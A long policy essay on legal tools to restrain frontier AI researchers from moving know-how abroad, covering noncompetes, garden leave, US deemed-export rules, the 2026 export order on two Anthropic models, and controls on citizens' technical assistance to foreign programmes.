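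In April 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule banning nearly all noncompetes nationwide. A federal judge in Texas set it aside that August, before it took effect, ruling that the agency had no power to make it. In September 2025 the Commission dropped its appeal and turned to challenging individual employers' noncompetes. Enforceability still depends on state law, and most states enforce noncompetes that their courts consider reasonable.

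Britain also enforces reasonable clauses, though perhaps not for much longer. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) considered a complete ban, a time limit, a ban below a salary threshold, and a combination of the last two. *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law* (James, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised legislation on 9 October 2026, saying some companies had gone "too far". The Budget that followed added little detail, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*, and the proposals were still to come in early November.

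Banning noncompetes only below a salary threshold would leave nearly all frontier AI researchers bound, because they earn far more than any threshold a government is likely to set. A complete ban would free them from noncompetes, but employers could still use garden leave, and Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects them to use more of it.

China's Labour Contract Law allows noncompetes only for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. It caps them at two years and requires the employer to pay monthly compensation throughout. If the contract doesn't specify an amount, courts use 30 per cent of the employee's average pay over the previous year. Germany also caps noncompetes at two years and requires compensation of at least half the person's former pay. France and Italy require payment too.

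### An employer with nothing left to protect

All of these laws assume the employer is still competing. *Restrictive covenants and reform*, by the law firm Ward Hadaway, explains that a noncompete clause is unenforceable in England unless it protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in scope, duration and area. The usual interests are trade secrets and customers. When a researcher takes a secret to a rival, her old employer may lose sales.

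If a treaty has barred Ruth's employer from frontier development, she takes no frontier business from it by joining a frontier lab abroad, because it has none. Any harm falls on the public. A court could fairly ask what business interest the company is protecting, since the security of the member states is not one.

A company barred from frontier development could still argue that it has a business to protect. It might be selling access to its old models, and a stronger foreign model could take those customers. It might hope to license its methods to the joint project. The ban might also end one day. English courts judge whether a clause was reasonable by the circumstances when it was signed, so the treaty alone would not void an earlier clause. But an injunction is at the judge's discretion, and a judge is unlikely to keep somebody out of work to protect a business that the employer is no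 longer allowed to carry on. The company's argument would also weaken each year as its old models lost customers.

Since *General Billposting v Atkinson* in 1909, an English employer that dismisses someone in breach of contract has generally lost the right to enforce the restrictions in that contract. A lab that closed its frontier division without giving proper notice could therefore accidentally release the staff it dismissed from their noncompetes.

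### Could the state take over the clause?

The joint project does have an interest in who builds frontier AI, so one solution is for it to hold the covenant. It could try this in several ways.

The simplest option is to offer each researcher a new contract that pays them to stay out of frontier work elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Assuming their pay averages $1 million a year, full compensation would cost $5 billion a year, and Germany's minimum of half pay would cost $2.5 billion. States that could afford to build AGI could afford this. But signing would be voluntary, so people who never meant to leave would take the money, and those with a good foreign offer could refuse it.

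The project could instead buy the excluded lab, or at least its frontier business, and take over the existing contracts. Courts have long been more willing to enforce a noncompete clause in the sale of a business than one in an employment contract. In the leading English case, Thorsten Nordenfelt, a Swedish arms maker, sold his gun and ammunition business and promised to stay out of the trade anywhere in the world for 25 years. When he later joined a Belgian competitor, the buyer sued, and in 1894 the House of Lords held him to his promise. The worldwide restriction was reasonable because his customers had been governments.

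California also has such an exception. A person who sells their whole stake in a company can agree not to compete with the buyer. Many AI researchers own shares, but the exception would not apply to those who don't. It also covers only areas where the company did business, which might leave out the countries the project worries about. And the sale must be real. In 1984 a California appeals court rejected an arrangement in which a medical group had made a doctor buy shares so that it could restrict him from competing.

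A noncompete clause rests, at least formally, on the researcher's agreement. The member states could instead pass a law against frontier work for outsiders, which would also cover researchers who refused to sign. They would then have to justify the restriction to people who had never agreed to it.

All these arrangements are difficult to enforce across borders. A treaty could oblige courts in member states to cooperate, but it would not bind courts in non-member states. Those courts apply their own rules about which foreign contracts to enforce, and they can refuse to enforce one that offends local public policy.

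Transferring the covenant to state ownership gives it a legitimate interest at home but may take away its best chance of enforcement abroad. In 1988 the High Court of Australia refused the British government's request to stop the publication of *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of Peter Wright, a retired officer of its security service. Wright had owed the service a duty of secrecy, and Australia was a close ally with a similar legal system, but the court refused because the claim sought to protect the governmental interests of a foreign state. A private company that sues over its own trade secrets can avoid this objection, but a joint project that sues to keep frontier AI under its members' control would face it.

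### Michigan's accident

Economists can measure the effects of noncompete clauses because American states sometimes change their laws on them. Michigan had banned the clauses since 1905. In 1985 its legislature passed an antitrust statute that repealed a number of old laws and, apparently by accident, the ban as well, so employers and inventors had no chance to prepare for the change.

Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, followed inventors through patent records. If an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company, they counted a change of job. They compared Michigan with states that went on refusing to enforce noncompetes:

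effect = (Michigan after − Michigan before) − (other states after − other states before)

The subtraction removes national trends, such as a recession that slows hiring everywhere. The study also controlled for the car industry, which dominated Michigan and had its own problems. Inventors' job mobility in Michigan fell by 8.1 per cent relative to the other states. It fell more among inventors whose skills were specific to one firm or to a narrow technical field, and frontier AI researchers probably resemble them.

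An 8 per cent fall would be too small to reassure a government worried about a few hundred people. But the estimate averages over all inventors, including many who had never signed a noncompete, so the effect on those who had must be larger. Patent records also don't show moves by inventors who never patented again.

*Regional Disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) used the same accident to study where inventors went. Compared with inventors elsewhere, Michigan's inventors became more likely after 1985 to leave for states that did not enforce noncompetes. The effect was strongest among inventors with more collaborators and more influential patents, so Michigan's employers lost some of the people they most wanted to keep.

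This is the most worrying result for the joint project, because every non-member state in effect doesn't enforce the project's covenants. But the result concerns moves within the United States, where an engineer can go from Detroit to San Francisco without a visa, a new language or any question about her loyalty. The pull of a foreign country should be weaker, though nobody has measured by how much.

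Noncompetes seem to slow invention too. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) examined many changes in state noncompete law and found that an average-sized increase in enforceability led to 16 to 19 per cent fewer patents over the next ten years. The Department for Business and Trade considers the wider literature unsettled. It cites Federal Trade Commission estimates that a national ban would raise patenting by 20 to 34 per cent but might cut research spending by up to 8.1 per cent, because employers would be less sure of keeping the benefits of research they paid for.

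Less innovation is normally a drawback, but in frontier AI it would be part of the purpose, at least under MIRI's plan for a long halt. If governments drew the restriction too widely, it would harm other work, for instance by keeping Ruth out of medical imaging because her new employer also trains large models.

### Paid and temporary

Restricted workers also earn less, because they can't use a rival's offer to bargain. The Department for Business and Trade cites a 2021 study in which stronger enforcement lowered earnings by as much as 4 per cent. Hawaii banned noncompetes for technology workers in 2015, and *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian et al., 2022) found that job mobility there rose by 11 per cent and new hires' pay by 4 per cent. However, in a 2019 study that the department also cites, employers provided 14 per cent more training under average enforcement than under none.

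Some of the harm from noncompetes comes from clauses that no court would uphold. About half the respondents in a British government survey thought their employer would be likely to enforce a noncompete, and few employees who knew about theirs had negotiated it. Fear of enforcement might help a government trying to contain know-how, but it mostly affects people who know nothing dangerous and has the least effect on someone who already plans to move abroad.

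Garden leave addresses much of the complaint about wages, since the researcher keeps her salary, and the restriction ends on a known date. Both features make it far milder than stopping her at an airport. But it can still make it harder for her to find a new job. A former DeepMind employee asked, in a remark that TechRepublic quotes from Business Insider, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" Her skills also go stale, which hurts her but is part of the restriction's appeal to the project.

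Garden leave is tolerable because it is short, but this also limits its use. English courts uphold noncompetes of more than twelve months only in exceptional circumstances, while the joint project might need its monopoly for many years. At the 3.5-fold annual rate of progress estimated earlier, a year's wait would cut Ruth's tenfold advantage to about threefold. A ban might slow progress to 1.5-fold a year, in which case she would still have a nearly sevenfold advantage after the wait. The government could renew the leave every year, but then it would no longer be temporary.

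### Ruth and Marek on leave

If their company were in California, Ruth and Marek could both accept the foreign offer immediately. Only their confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law would limit them, and neither has copied anything.

Suppose instead that the company is in London and puts both of them on twelve months' garden leave. Ruth has a house, a pension and a salary in Britain, so a court order would hurt her if she broke the terms. She will probably wait. If she leaves early and the company challenges her, she can argue that the company has no frontier business left to protect, and she might win.

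Marek remains an employee during the leave, so his visa normally lets him stay in the country. A noncompete clause would start on the day his job ended, leaving him with no work and little time to remain. The leave is useful for him mainly because it gives the joint project a year to offer him a post. If he flies home in the second month, the company can stop his pay and sue him. But his new employer can make up the pay, and a court in his own country, whose government may have wanted him back, would decide whether to enforce the British contract.

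## Deemed-export rules

When a company in the United States explains controlled technology to a foreign employee in its own office, US law treats this as an export to that employee's country, known as a deemed export. Unlike noncompete clauses and garden leave, the rule does not depend on a contract or on an employer with a business to protect. A government could use it to keep frontier training methods from foreign staff, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly applied it to two AI models.

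### Four questions

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. Four questions determine whether a conversation in an American lab needs a licence.

1. Is the information "technology"? The regulations define this as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, such as a chip or a program. Source code, which programmers write and read, also counts. Object code, the version a computer runs, does not count for deemed exports, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* specifies.
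2. Has somebody released it? Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a release can be a conversation, a written message or a look at equipment, provided that it reveals the technology. No file has to change hands.
3. Is the recipient a foreign person? Citizens, green-card holders and people with protected status, such as refugees, are exempt, as the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* explains. Everyone else counts as a national of the country where they most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency, so an Iranian who has become Canadian counts as Canadian.
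4. Would the company need a licence to send the same technology to that country? If not, it can tell the colleague whatever it likes.

The separate regulations for weapons are stricter about citizenship. They count every citizenship a person has ever held, according to Learn Export Compliance.

The civilian rules do not cover information that is already published, including papers a frontier lab posts online, or the content of ordinary university courses. They also exclude fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions on doing so. The research exclusion no longer applies once a company decides to keep its results proprietary, so the rules cover most of what a frontier lab keeps to itself.

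The regulations also apply to American technology abroad. If a Dutch company shows it to a Brazilian engineer in Amsterdam, that is a deemed re-export to Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.20 Activities that are not deemed reexports* waives the licence for many such cases. One waiver covers regular employees who are citizens only of certain friendly countries, including all eight that Forethought proposes as founders of its project alongside the United States. For other employees, a company can screen for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo, such as frequent travel, a home or a salary there. Under the section, nationality alone does not bar anyone.

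### What the rule misses

These rules control what foreigners learn, and a citizen who wants to emigrate can do so without asking BIS. If she then explains a controlled method to foreign colleagues, she has released it and may need a licence. The law covers what she tells people after she lands, when it is hardest to detect, and leaves the journey alone. (Other rules, on assistance to foreign programmes, follow US citizens abroad.)

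The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defined a release more broadly, to include applying abroad personal knowledge or technical experience gained in the United States. BIS rewrote the definition in 2016, and the current version has no such clause. This matters for tacit knowledge, because an emigrant who silently steers a training run away from a mistake she has seen before may have revealed nothing to anyone.

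A second gap concerns people who learned the technology lawfully. If a company needed no licence to teach a foreign engineer its methods, he will still know them if the government later controls them. He may then need a licence to pass them on, because American technology stays subject to the regulations wherever it goes. Enforcing this would be difficult once he had mixed the methods with other people's ideas. Foreign technology that contains controlled American technology is exempt from the regulations if the American part makes up no more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries. A company can calculate that share for a machine with American parts, but it is hard to see how anyone would calculate it for a training recipe that came partly from memory.

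The rule also does not help against a covert domestic project if everyone on it is a citizen or holds a green card, because nothing they tell each other counts as an export.

### The control on model weights

Until 2025, export controls on AI applied almost entirely to chips. In January of that year, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the diffusion rule. Besides restricting chips, it required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere in the world. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, a tenth of the limit in Forethought's proposal.

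The rule had large exceptions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, explains that companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could export controlled weights, except to countries under arms embargoes. Models with freely downloadable weights were exempt, as were closed models less powerful than the best freely downloadable model. But the rule did cover weights that a foreign company had trained abroad if it had used controlled American chips.

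BIS said it chose to control weights because a model's architecture and code are "often either publicly documented or subject to reverse engineering", which may be much easier than training new weights. The diffusion rule therefore did not control the training methods a researcher could carry out of the country in her head, which are what matters when researchers leave.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, but it did not change the regulations. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the announcement was itself a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned clients that the diffusion rule therefore remained legally in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally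 rescind it until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable was a version of Mythos 5, the company's strongest model for cybersecurity, with extra safeguards against misuse. Three days later, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting either model to any destination or releasing it to any foreign person, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

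The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign customers from its American ones, so it turned both models off for everybody that night. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

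Anthropic understood that somebody had shown the government a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives two accounts of the jailbreak. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

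Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic could use the model too. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this second letter did not exempt Fable 5. So for four days, foreign engineers at Anthropic were allowed on paper to use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which had more safeguards.

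On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic began restoring access the next day. It had added filters to block more cybersecurity tasks, and it promised to give the government future models to test before release.

The order is the closest the United States has come to a deemed-export control on frontier AI, but it restricted only the use of two finished models. On 13 June, a foreign engineer who had helped to train Fable 5 could not lawfully use it. But she could still have resigned that morning and flown home with everything she remembered about how to build it, and an American colleague could have gone with her.

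### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce relied on two powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in listed countries. BIS regularly sends such "is-informed" letters about shipments of chip equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found this directive unprecedented in breadth because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

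The main legal doubt was whether a person who types a question into a model has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating the exchange as a release is a considerable stretch. The user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

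One possible answer for Commerce was distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs of this. If enough questions can extract a model's abilities, access to the model begins to resemble a transfer. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues in reply that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with much effort, yet the regulations exempt object code from the deemed-export rule. Rozenshtein suggests arguing instead that some of a model's answers count as technology because they help people build controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking those answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop them.

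Almost everyone agrees that model weights are a better fit for export controls. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would have mainly affected the foreign employees who work with the weights directly. Rozenshtein warns that such a control might have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

No court settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

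A control on training methods would avoid the hardest of these questions. An engineer who explains a training recipe to a foreign colleague has released technology in the ordinary sense, and establishing that requires no theory about cloud services. The June order was legally weak because it covered people who only used the models. The joint project's controls would cover people who know how to make them, so the order is a poor guide to what a court would allow in the project's case.

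### What the United States controls now

As of early December 2026, the United States has no general export control on AI know-how. The control on weights and the order to Anthropic are no longer in force. The rule BIS issued in November deals with advanced chips, related software and technology, and data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip engineer may therefore need a licence to explain her work to a foreign colleague. A researcher who trains language models generally needs one only if the recipient is in an embargoed country or has a prohibited purpose, such as helping a military intelligence service.

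BIS could change this within a day by sending another letter. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional hearing in July that the June letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of models. In August the administration reportedly finalised a "voluntary framework" for frontier models without publishing it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary in name only. However, the framework concerns the release of models, not the movement or conversations of the people who train them.

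A more orderly method would be to put frontier training methods on the control list. BIS has a temporary category for items it has not yet classified, and Mayer Brown suggests using it for advanced models. The controlled methods would be hard to define. For many listed items, the control covers only technology that is peculiarly responsible for the performance that makes the item sensitive. A setting that stabilises very large training runs might qualify, but general skill at running experiments would not. A rule broad enough to include that skill would also restrict people working on medical imaging.

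### Code and speech

Ruth could get around such a list by publishing what she knows, because published technology is exempt. The government could prevent this by limiting the exemption, as it already does for some encryption software and for files that let a machine produce a gun. But requiring a licence to publish restricts speech, and American courts are more suspicious of restrictions that apply before someone speaks than of penalties afterwards.

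The leading cases come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and officials told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him, two to one. It held that source code of this kind was expression and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, with no firm deadline and no adequate court review. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. Before the rehearing, the government relaxed the rules, and the case ended without a final answer.

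Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had a similar dispute over programs for his course on computing and the law. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court did not decide whether the restriction was lawful, and sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new rules. These decisions establish that code can be speech, but they do not establish a right to export it.

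Courts have been more willing to allow controls on private transfers than on publication. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, let a Chinese student and an Iranian student work with restricted data from an Air Force project on drones. A jury convicted him under the weapons rules, a judge sentenced him to four years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2011. The data were specific, and he had received warnings. Roth's case would be the closer comparison for a ban on telling foreign colleagues about a named training method, and Bernstein's for a ban on publishing it.

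The procedure would matter as much as the subject. American law usually allows licensing of speech only with clear criteria, a quick decision and access to a judge. The June letter offered little of this. It applied "until further notice", and the 2018 Act exempts most export decisions from the usual form of judicial review. Anthropic was also then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and a federal judge has ruled that the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company was unlawful retaliation for its speech. That ruling did not concern the export order, but it shows why a power to restrict one company by private letter needs outside checks.

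### Nationality and foreign staff

The deemed-export rule treats two people with identical knowledge and intentions differently because of their nationality. Its defenders can reply that the concern is foreign governments, which have more influence over their own citizens, particularly those with family at home. American courts also give the federal government wide latitude to treat citizens and foreigners differently.

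Nationality is still a crude measure of that risk. A Chinese citizen with a green card is exempt, while one waiting for a green card is not, even if both have parents in Beijing. A US citizen in secret talks with a foreign lab is also exempt. The substantive-contacts test for companies abroad is a better measure because it covers money, travel and business ties. But it also requires employers to examine their staff's private lives, and it could count a family visit against an engineer even though such visits are innocent for nearly everyone.

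Companies sometimes exclude more people than the law requires. An employer faces severe penalties for an illegal export and may find it safer not to hire a foreigner. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and had wrongly blamed export rules. The department dropped the case in 2025, so no court ruled on the allegations.

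For frontier AI, the practical objection is probably stronger than the legal one. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that, among the top researchers at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Many of those with foreign degrees will since have become citizens or permanent residents, so the figures overstate how many researchers a deemed-export rule would cover. Still, Rozenshtein argues that even a control on weights alone would make it very difficult for American labs to recruit the foreign talent they depend on.

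Licences and exemptions can reduce the damage, as Lutnick's second letter did for Anthropic's foreign staff. A joint project could go further and treat citizens of all member states as domestic, much as BIS already does for some employees abroad. The restrictions would then fall only on researchers from non-member states. The project is most worried about these researchers, but turning them away from member-state labs would lead some of them to work for the governments it wants to keep behind.

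### Japan's test of influence

A deemed-export rule can depend on residence rather than nationality. Japan's foreign exchange and trade law, for example, used to count a foreigner as a resident once she had taken a job in Japan or lived there for six months. A Japanese company could then share controlled technology with her without a licence.

Since May 2022, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry has also required a licence for sharing such technology with three categories of residents under strong foreign influence.

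- People who work for a foreign government or company under an employment contract or something similar, with exceptions where the Japanese employer's instructions take priority.
- People who receive substantial benefits from a foreign government, with a quarter of annual income as the usual threshold.
- People who act in Japan on a foreign government's instructions.

Japanese citizens can fall into any of these categories. A Tokyo professor with a paid post at a foreign university may need a licence to receive technology that his foreign-born assistant can receive freely. The Japanese test is fairer than the American one and addresses the actual worry more directly. But it depends heavily on honesty, because employers mostly rely on staff to declare their foreign ties, and someone secretly working for another government is unlikely to do that.

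Both systems govern who may receive technology. Researchers at an excluded lab have already received it, so neither system addresses the problem a joint project would face on its first day.

### Ruth and Marek under export law

Suppose Ruth and Marek's company is American, and BIS put the company's main training methods on the control list shortly before the team dissolved. Ruth is a US citizen, and Marek, who has no green card, comes from a country to which exporting the methods requires a licence.

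| Event | Is an export licence necessary? |
|---|---|
| The company teaches Marek another listed method | Yes |
| The company teaches Ruth the same method | No |
| Either of them flies to the foreign lab, carrying no files | No |
| Ruth advises the lab by video call from home | Yes, if she reveals a listed method |
| Either of them explains a listed method after arriving | Yes |
| Ruth publishes the method | No, unless BIS removes the exemption |
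| Ruth joins a secret project staffed only by US citizens | No |

The list would be most useful against the video call. Ruth would still be in the United States, where prosecutors could obtain her messages and a judge could send her to prison for up to 20 years. An export control would therefore be useful even alongside the strictest limits on her movement.

It would do much less about Marek. He learned the methods when no licence was necessary, and the deemed-export rule does not prevent him from going home. He would break American law by explaining them there, but his own government may have asked him to. BIS could have kept the methods from him only by listing them before he joined the team, and the company might then have lost his contributions to them.

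## Controls on citizens' technical assistance to foreign programmes

Export rules restrict what an emigrant may reveal, so they miss much of the tacit knowledge she uses at a foreign lab. A technical assistance control restricts the help itself, by forbidding a person to work for a foreign programme or requiring her to get a licence first, even when no controlled item crosses a border. It can also apply to her abroad, because a state may regulate its own citizens' conduct wherever they are.

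Governments have restricted their citizens from helping foreign programmes with reactors, missiles, spying and fighter-pilot training. Since 2022 the United States has also used such a control against Chinese chip factories. None of these controls covers frontier AI specifically, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could bring one American rule closer to covering it without new legislation.

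### The American support rule

Section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations forbids any "US person" to "support" certain foreign activities without a licence. Support can mean moving goods between foreign countries. But as the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* (the government's online text of the rule) sets out, it also includes any "contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist or benefit one of these activities:

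- nuclear explosive devices, except in a list of exempt countries
- missiles, in countries that the United States lists for missile proliferation or embargoes most strictly
- chemical and biological weapons anywhere, and whole plants for making certain ingredients of chemical weapons in most countries
- military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and the most heavily embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea.

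The Bureau of Industry and Security counts citizens, green-card holders, refugees and others with protected status as US persons, wherever they live. It also counts anyone physically in the United States. Marek is therefore a US person under this rule until he leaves the country, although the deemed-export rule treats him as a foreigner during the same period.

The rule has no time limit and applies wherever the person learned her skills, whether or not they are secret. Liability depends on what she knows about the purpose of the work. Under the regulations, knowledge includes awareness that a prohibited purpose is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if she deliberately avoids the facts. Someone who honestly doesn't know the purpose commits no offence, so a researcher deceived into joining a covert project through a convincing front company would be protected from prosecution.

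Military intelligence is also defined narrowly, as the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of a country's armed forces, which leaves out civilian spy agencies and most of the army. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed adding other military users, military production and intelligence agencies generally. As of August 2026, the rule contained none of these additions, though Congress has authorised controls on Americans' help to foreign "military, security, or intelligence services".

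Neither list includes commercial frontier labs. Congress could add them, but otherwise BIS would have to connect a lab's work to weapons or to one of those services.

### When a job at a Chinese AI lab needs a licence

In May 2025, on the day it announced the end of the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance on AI training. Its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* warned that Americans may need a licence to help train models for companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The statement is narrower than the near-ban on working for Chinese AI companies that some lawyers and journalists took it to be. An employee needs a licence only if all of the following are true:

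1. She is a US person.
2. She knows that her work will help, or may help, to train a model for a company with its headquarters in one of those countries. The location of her own office makes no difference.
3. She knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

An American who improves a shopping assistant in Alibaba's Singapore office meets the first two conditions and can keep her job. If her manager tells her that a naval intelligence unit has ordered a version, she has to stop or apply for a licence. BIS presumes it will refuse such applications.

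The third condition is easier to apply to a missile factory than to a general-purpose model, which an intelligence analyst can use as easily as a student can. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services. It is unclear whether an American engineer at DeepSeek who read that article would "know" enough to need a licence. Her lawyer would probably advise her to resign, even though a prosecutor might struggle to prove that the military used the model she worked on.

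The statement is guidance and does not change the regulation. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* argues that the statement nevertheless gives exporters "knowledge" that can trigger a licence requirement. This argument is more persuasive for a company that rents out thousands of chips and can investigate its customers than for an individual employee. A general warning about Chinese AI gives her little knowledge of what will happen to her own model.

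BIS restricts chip exports more strictly than technical help from Americans. According to Morrison Foerster, under BIS's rule of November 2026 an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s by BIS's measure of chip performance. The exporter needs the licence even if the Chinese customer has no military connection. An American who goes to work for that customer, training models on those same chips, still needs a licence only if she knows of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose.

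BIS could narrow this difference by using a power in section 744.6 that it has already used against a whole industry. It may notify US persons, individually or through a published notice, that they need a licence because an activity "could involve" support for a listed purpose. It can do so orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. The person's own knowledge of the purpose then matters much less, because BIS has already made the judgement.

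### Chip engineers in October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released broad restrictions on China's chip industry, which its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) later revised. As part of these restrictions, BIS informed US persons that helping China make advanced chips could support weapons of mass destruction and therefore needed a licence. This requirement took effect on 12 October, so people had five days to check whether their work was still legal.

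Many senior people in China's chip industry had moved to the United States to study, taken citizenship and later returned to China. The Wall Street Journal identified at least 43 American citizens in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, told its American engineers to stop development work. The memory-chip maker YMTC asked American staff in key technical jobs to leave, according to the Financial Times. The American suppliers KLA and Lam Research pulled their staff out of YMTC's factory, and the Dutch company ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

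A widely shared post that week falsely claimed that every American in Chinese chip manufacturing had resigned overnight. Gerald Yin, the founder of the toolmaker AMEC and then a US citizen, remained its chairman. In 2025 the company's annual report listed him as a Chinese citizen. There is no reliable public count of how many people stopped work, left China or gave up their citizenship. The Journal's figure of 43 includes only senior staff at listed companies whom the rule might have affected.

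Some companies went further than the current version of the rule requires. Its chip provisions apply to people who approve, deliver or service certain equipment and materials. They exempt clerical work and other work not directly related to supplying or servicing specific items. They also exempt Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, unless a Chinese company owns a majority. ASML's American engineers would qualify for that exemption today. An engineer at a Chinese factory who only improves its manufacturing process may fall outside these provisions, since she doesn't ship or service anything. But in October 2022 few employers wanted to test the rule's limits, because a mistake could lead to a prison sentence.

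A short notice got many skilled people to stop work within days, without a trial or controls at airports, which is encouraging for a government that wants quick compliance. It is much harder to say whether the notice held China back. SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones by the following year, but BIS had restricted chipmaking machines at the same time as people, and nobody has separated the two effects.

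Yin's case is less encouraging. The rule applied to him only because he was American. Once he was no longer a citizen, his knowledge was still in China, but the United States had lost its main legal power over how he used it.

### Four other laws

BIS's rule depends on the purpose of the work, but several other laws depend on the kind of work or the person's former job and would be easier to adapt to frontier AI.

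| Law | Who must comply | What they may not do without permission | For how long | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US support rule | US persons anywhere, and anyone in the United States | Help with listed weapons or military intelligence | While they remain US persons | 20 years and $1 million |
| US Part 810 | People and companies under US jurisdiction | Help with foreign production of nuclear material, including civil reactors | No end date | 10 years, or life if they intend to harm the United States or help a foreign state |
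| US defence-services rule | US persons | Help foreigners to design, make or use military equipment, or train foreign forces | No end date | 20 years and $1 million |
| US limits on former intelligence staff | People who held certain intelligence posts | Do security-related work for foreign governments or companies they control | 30 months, or for life for China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Syria | 5 years and a fine |
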